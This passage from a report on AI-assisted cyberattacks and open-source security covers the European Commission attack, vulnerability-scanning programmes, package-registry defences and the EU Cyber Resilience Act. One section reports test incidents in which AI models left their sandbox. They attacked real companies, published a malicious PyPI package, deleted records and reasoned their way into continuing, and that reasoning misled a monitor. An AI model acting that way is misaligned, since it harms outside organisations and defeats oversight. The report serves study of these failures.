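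The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the best-known organisation to report an AI-assisted attack. It detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It did not tell the public until 19 November, after the news site POLITICO had reported the attack.

Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The attackers did not directly cause all of the disruption, because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) adds that the Commission's highest crisis-management body reportedly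 held an urgent meeting in early November.

On 19 November, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole. Four days later the Commission warned of a leak from EU Academy, a website offering courses to people outside the EU institutions. The attackers had taken names and email addresses, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The leak does not contradict Regnier's statement, because most EU Academy users are not staff. The Commission had not established how many people the leak affected, and Regnier would not say whether the attack was under control.

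#### How much did AI do?

The Commission has not explained what AI tools did in the attack on the European Union. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Regnier's phrase "AI-generated cybercampaign", which sounds as if a model planned and ran everything, but Regnier also said simply that the attack was "done with AI tools".

The evidence for ARTEX in particular is good but indirect. An EU official told POLITICO that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it. In a post on 4 November, CERT-EU said it was "highly likely" that someone had used ARTEX in attacks on the institutions it protects, but it did not confirm that the Commission was among them.

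The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Regnier declined to name anyone on 19 November, and Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported a suspicion of Chinese backing four days later. The use of ARTEX doesn't show who was responsible, because both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

#### Was open-source software the way in?

The Commission has not publicly said how the attackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exploited open-source software. There is only weak evidence for PHP2Shell, an obvious candidate because the attack came to light the day after PHP released its emergency fixes. Attackers using ARTEX have exploited many kinds of weakness, including stolen passwords and suppliers' poorly protected systems. The only open-source software reported to have played a role in this attack is ARTEX, the tool the attackers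 used.

This attack is easy to confuse with an earlier one that came through open source. In March 2026, someone stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the Commission's cloud account, including names, email addresses and the contents of emails. CERT-EU concluded with high confidence that the thieves got in through TeamPCP's compromise of Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for flaws. Officials have not linked the March and October incidents. Only the March theft is a confirmed supply-chain attack, and AI has an established role only in the October attack.

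### Tests that reached real systems

AI models have also broken into real organisations during tests, without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had access to the internet. In each incident, Claude was taking a test built by the security company Irregular, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

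In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a longer assessment of the first three. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Some of the 15 systems may have been automated scanners, since security companies routinely install new packages to inspect them.

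The other incidents did not involve a package registry:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

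The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, without human instructions along the way. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in these tests.

#### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated, and the company accepted this as what they believed. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

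Anthropic later reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

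Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise. It could not identify a single cause in the training. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently.

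This episode shows that people who rely on recovered transcripts can misread why a model acted. Anthropic had complete logs of its own models and still misjudged, at first, why they acted as they did. One of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. An investigator with only a few captured files from someone else's agent can establish what the agent did far more easily than why.

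Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. In another incident, an OpenAI test agent reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for Sophos, calls the Hugging Face incident a failure of containment and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but also thinks a model should behave acceptably when isolation fails.

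### Scale, autonomy and the role of open source

| Case | Confirmed reach | AI's share of the work | Known losses | Role of open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage, September 2025 | A few of about 30 targets | 80–90%, by Anthropic's estimate | Stolen data, amount unpublished | Supplied many of the attackers' tools |
| Apereo CAS, October 2026 | Three companies | Large, with frequent human correction | Passwords and certificate keys | Entry point |
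| European Commission, October 2026 | One institution | Undisclosed | Names and email addresses, over ten days of disruption | Reported attack tool, entry point undisclosed |
| Claude tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Four incidents, with 15 systems installing the PyPI package | Nearly all, once the test had begun | User data accessed, some records deleted | Delivery route in one incident |

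In these cases, the more autonomous attacks did not do more harm. The test models worked almost entirely alone but achieved little that a criminal would have wanted, while the Apereo attacker kept intervening and improved with each victim. An attack that needs no human decisions is still alarming because one person could run a great many at once, but so far human direction has made the agents more effective.

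The number of targets is a poor guide to scale, for the same reason that the number of attempts was with PHP2Shell. An agent lets an attacker try another 200 organisations with little extra effort, so the number of targets grows much faster than the number of break-ins. In all four cases, the confirmed harm was to particular organisations. None of the attackers had a method that worked against a large part of the internet.

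No one in these cases tried to damage an open-source project. CAS was a way into companies that used it, and there are no reports that its maintainers' own systems were involved. The PyPI incident came closest to a supply-chain attack, but the model published a new package that few people had reason to install, whereas ChainDrop infected established packages.

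## What is being done to protect open source, and how well does it work?

The best-known defence programmes of 2026 began by searching for flaws. AI companies gave defenders early access to their strongest models and scanned open-source projects themselves, and they soon found far more flaws than maintainers could fix. Later efforts focused more on writing patches, paying people to review them and getting operators to install them.

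### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. Its partners, who numbered about 50 by May, use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and passes some findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

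Only the open-source scans have a public running total. The November figures below come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from an Openwall mailing-list post (Openwall, 2026) that quotes the dashboard.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
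| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

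Anthropic has also fallen behind on its own reporting. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many real ones, and an attacker could find one of these before its maintainer hears of it.

#### Is the true number of fixes 629 or 217?

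VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why this figure is lower than 629. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

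The higher number is more plausible. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and a published CVE usually comes with a fix. VulnCheck also describes 7,349 findings as "made public", but most of these ledger entries contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the flaw's details instead of the details themselves. The fingerprint lets outsiders check later that Anthropic did not change the details. Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was asking people to trust it. The fingerprints partly answer that complaint, but outsiders still can't use them to judge the flaws.

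VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in finding fault with a rival source, but its point about duplicates is good. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. A bulk update may explain the jump, but the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first.

Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but only about a sixth of all findings had been reviewed. The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Mythos's severity ratings are less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical, and they agreed with 62% of those ratings.

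Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, according to VulnCheck. This may mean that most were of little use to them, or that maintainers fixed the dangerous ones in time, which was the project's purpose.

#### Companies that fix their own code

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from open-source scanning between April and October. Only some partners answered the survey behind their figure, and Anthropic thinks the real effect is at least five times larger.

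Partners can also fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says these customers were fast because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But Firefox is open source too, so the speed probably depends on whether a project has paid staff.

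#### Reports without human review

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that human checking was the bottleneck. The company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports straight to projects that sign up, without human review.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports. The service can help those projects find more flaws, but it moves the work of checking reports from Anthropic to the maintainers, so a project that is already overwhelmed has little reason to join. curl signed up and got 45 reports, of which 41 were useful, though most described trivial bugs.

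### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project, starting with a conversation about which parts of the code have had the least attention. OpenAI says engineers help write the patches and tests, and check the models' findings before maintainers see them.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, which had already accepted 37 of them. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed eight problems within hours. An undated later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases:

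| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch accepted by the project | 472 | 23% |

The 23% is almost twice Glasswing's rate, but the two are not strictly comparable. Projects apply to join Patch the Planet, so their maintainers probably have some time for it, and Glasswing has reported many of its flaws only recently. Even with engineers paid to write fixes, two thirds of the issues had no patch.

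KIberblick's own, much smaller scanning service has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of those flaws have been fixed. Its staff check every finding and include a reproducible demonstration. KIberblick is advertising its own work, and an average of eight flaws per project is easier to handle than hundreds. Still, results from the three programmes suggest that a larger share of flaws gets fixed when they are carefully checked and reported in modest numbers.

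The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, reached a similar view after a month with Mythos. Its *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) reports that human oversight and the procedures for reproducing and checking flaws mattered at least as much as the model.

AI-written patches can add new security problems, according to research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News. A maintainer who receives a ready-made fix still has to review it.

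### Industry coalitions

Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five industry efforts, all announced between May and July:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat
- Athena, from Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
- OSERA, from a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector
- The Open Secure AI Alliance, from the chip company NVIDIA

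The US government added a sixth effort in July, the Gold Eagle programme. It is meant to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities and gets them patched, for both open-source software and critical infrastructure companies.

Lightwell is by far the largest effort, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, compared with Chainguard's $50 million and 100 engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Lightwell's total is $250,000 per engineer, roughly what an American company spends on one for a year, so much of it may be staff time. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission was to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers, and it is not a fund for maintainers.

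These efforts address a gap. Chainguard's security chief said that banks had used AI to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". But maintainers already receive reports of the same flaw from several people, and separate organisations each collecting and forwarding reports could create more duplicates. Akrites and Gold Eagle would help most if other organisations sent their findings through them, so that a maintainer received one report per flaw.

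### Paying for maintainers' time

OpenSSF's grant programme, Alpha-Omega, pays for security work at open-source projects and foundations. Google and Microsoft started it in 2022 with $5 million, a thousandth of the sum announced for Lightwell. Other companies have since contributed money. In May 2026, Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process bug reports. The Eclipse Foundation also got access to Glasswing through Alpha-Omega.

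PHP shows that funding an audit does not ensure that the problems it uncovers get fixed. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded the audit that led to the first signs of PHP2Shell, but nobody had funded enough people to act on them, and the repair stalled until 2026. By then, the PHP Foundation had its new Ecosystem Security Team, and Calif had shown that the danger was real.

OpenSSF reached the same conclusion in November, when it urged governments to fund both audits and the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to resolve their findings. Funding alone would not have settled the PHP team's disagreement over which fix to choose.

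Private companies contribute too, though the sums are small. Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) reported on 22 October that the software company Sentry would divide $1 million among maintainers, foundations and projects it depends on.

OpenSSF has an interest in warning that open-source security is underfunded, because it runs a programme that distributes money for it. The figures from curl, PHP and Glasswing independently support its case, but they do not show that OpenSSF is the best organisation to receive the money.

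### Better reports

The load has also increased for the OpenSSL team, which told Poireault that it had gone from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

That month OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which runs KubeCon, published the guide by Aniszczyk and colleagues. Besides a proof of concept, they ask researchers for a proposed patch wherever possible, and for tests that would catch the flaw if it returned. They also ask researchers to say how they used AI and to check whether someone has already found the problem.

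The guide advises maintainers to publish a threat model, which describes how people should use the software and which attacks the project tries to prevent. AI models often report "amazing" flaws that an attacker could exploit only if they already had full control of the machine. A threat model lets researchers and their tools discard such findings before submitting them. Maintainers can also cite it when they reject a report.

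Some evidence suggests that this works. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python encryption projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false findings. It also found that even simple AI tools are good at recognising duplicates if they compare the affected lines of code. Severity is harder to judge, because models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical.

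Asking for proof that a flaw is real and a check for duplicates will probably save maintainers more time than asking for a patch, because assessing a report usually takes longer than fixing the flaw. A proposed patch can also be wrong, like the backwards one curl received from Anthropic's scanner.

The guide is also voluntary. Careful researchers mostly follow such advice anyway, and the people who send unchecked AI output are the least likely to read it. Maintainers can refuse reports that break their rules, but they have to read at least part of a report to tell whether it does. The guide acknowledges that many projects cannot afford the AI tools that would help them sort reports.

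### Keeping malicious packages out

None of these programmes would have stopped ChainDrop or the Axios attack, because neither depended on a flaw in anyone's code. Registries and developers have three main defences against planted code.

**Databases of malicious packages.** OpenSSF maintains a public list of packages that researchers have identified as malicious. Security tools can check a package against the list before it is installed, and companies can search their machines for anything on it. The list doesn't protect the first victims, because somebody has to discover a malicious package before it can be listed.

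**Trusted publishing** removes the need to store the long-lived tokens that worms steal. The maintainer tells the registry which project and build process may release a package. When that process runs, the registry checks its identity and issues a credential that expires within minutes.

Some package tools can reject any version released more recently than a chosen period, such as a week. By the end of that period, researchers have often found the malicious versions. A simpler way to delay updates is version pinning, where a developer names an exact version and changes it only on purpose. The guest article in SiliconANGLE recommends pinning because it gives a company days or weeks to examine a new release.

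| | Axios | ChainDrop | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Later installations only | Later installations only | Later installations only |
| No stored tokens | Would have blocked the method used | Would have slowed the spread, but not stopped the first infection | No effect |
| Waiting a week | Would have protected most users | Would have protected most users | No effect |

The Axios attackers published with a stolen token, so removing all such tokens would have blocked that method. But they also had access to the maintainer's computer and might have tried to release their code through his GitHub account instead. The ChainDrop attackers did this with keyv. Trusted publishing does not help if the attacker controls the project's own release system.

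A one-week wait looks like the most effective of the three. The infected versions of Axios were available for about three hours and those of keyv for 100 minutes, so a week's wait would have avoided both. It would have made no difference with the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

But waiting also delays urgent fixes. Attacks on firewalls through PHP2Shell began about two days after the release. A developer who waits a week before installing any update is therefore safer from worms but more exposed to newly published flaws. The sensible compromise is to let known security fixes through early, though an attacker can label a malicious update as a security fix. Waiting also works only if someone examines new packages immediately. Security companies' automated scanners do this, so waiting should still work even if most developers do it.

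Projects on smaller code hosts have less protection, so maintainers who leave the large platforms for more independence can lose some security. A registry must set up trusted publishing separately for each build service, and registries began with a few large ones, such as GitHub and GitLab. A project that runs its own server, or uses a small non-profit host, may therefore have to publish with a long-lived token. GitHub also searches public code for leaked tokens and alerts the companies that issued them. A small host may lack the staff and agreements to do this.

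### Getting fixes installed

OpenSSF's November recommendations also cover the delay in adopting fixes once they exist. It wants vendors to put corrected versions into their products, give customers clear instructions, and make updating easy by default. Customers should not need specialist knowledge to deal with avoidable weaknesses in the products they buy. Governments can help through their own purchasing as well as through laws. PHP2Shell confirmed a position OpenSSF already held in 2023, when it told the US government that faster adoption of fixed components should be the first priority.

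Unlike recommendations, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding. It applies to companies that sell software, or devices containing software, in the EU, and takes effect in two main stages.

Since September 2026, manufacturers that sell products in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in them, sending a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the attacks. The OpenSSF podcast episode *Securing the Source* (2026) lists this deadline among the pressures on companies that build on open source. The October firewall attacks were the kind of event the reporting rule covers, at least for vendors that sell the affected firewalls in the EU.

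From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to:

- Design new products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years
- Keep a list of the software components in each product
- Tell the maintainer when they find a flaw in an open-source component, and share any fix they have written

Volunteers who publish software without selling it are exempt. Foundations that support commercially used projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

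#### Will the Act bury maintainers in fixes?

Robinson fears that a thousand manufacturers could send one maintainer nearly identical patches. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 25 working weeks. This could happen because the Act requires manufacturers to share fixes, but not to coordinate with each other first or check whether the maintainer already has a fix. The fines can be large, so a company's lawyers may prefer to send an unnecessary report rather than risk missing a required one.

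The Act makes companies responsible for code they use for free. The firewalls that attackers broke into ran PHP versions that the maintainers no longer supported. Under the main rules, the manufacturer of a similar new product would have to keep it secure during the support period by writing fixes, paying someone else to write them, or moving to a supported version. With a list of components, the vendor could also have quickly identified which products contained PHP, though manufacturers do not have to give customers the list.

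The Act will probably do more good than harm for fixes that only manufacturers can deliver. Its effect on maintainers depends largely on whether companies pool their work. A thousand manufacturers could together pay a few engineers to agree on one patch with the maintainer, which would be cheaper for everyone. Foundations and clearinghouses such as Akrites have about a year to make that the easiest option. Robinson's scenario has not been tested yet, because the reports manufacturers already have to make go to the authorities, not to maintainers.

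### Professionally maintained forks

Some projects have no maintainer to receive a patch. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, proposed an answer in a June post, *The Hardest Fork*, which Tech Newsday summarises as two plans. The first is a trusted organisation that would check reports, pass patches to maintainers and help them respond, so that maintainers do not receive separate batches from many groups.

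The second plan is a "maintainer of last resort", an organisation that would fork a project (copy its code and continue it as a separate version) if nobody could fix it through the normal process. Open-source licences already allow this. Lorenc wants to do it for thousands of projects at once because he thinks a model can now find hundreds of flaws overnight in little-known software.

Chainguard sells maintained versions of open-source software, so it would profit if companies decided the originals were no longer safe to use directly. Lorenc could still be right about abandoned code. Companies already pay for extended support for old software, and the Cyber Resilience Act will give them another reason to do so.

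The main practical difficulty is getting people to switch to a fork, which protects only those who install it. Old packages mostly reach users as dependencies of other packages, whose developers would each have to change a name or setting. Many teams still download vulnerable versions of Log4j even though a free fix is available under the same name, so they are unlikely to look for a fork.

Forks can also divide maintenance work. If companies pay for separate versions, fewer people may send fixes back to the original, and each new flaw has to be fixed several times. Lorenc describes competing versions of critical software as one possible future, but prefers a coordinated effort. That would require him to ensure that fixes are public and go back to the original project whenever someone is there to accept them.

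Somebody would also have to decide when a project is abandoned. A slow maintainer may be ill or busy, as XZ's was, and the attack on XZ began with strangers offering to take over. A maintainer of last resort would need clear rules for contacting the existing maintainer and a way to prove its identity. Maintainers would also have to trust it with undisclosed flaws. Chainguard made that trust harder to earn in October, when it published PHP's fix before the agreed release.
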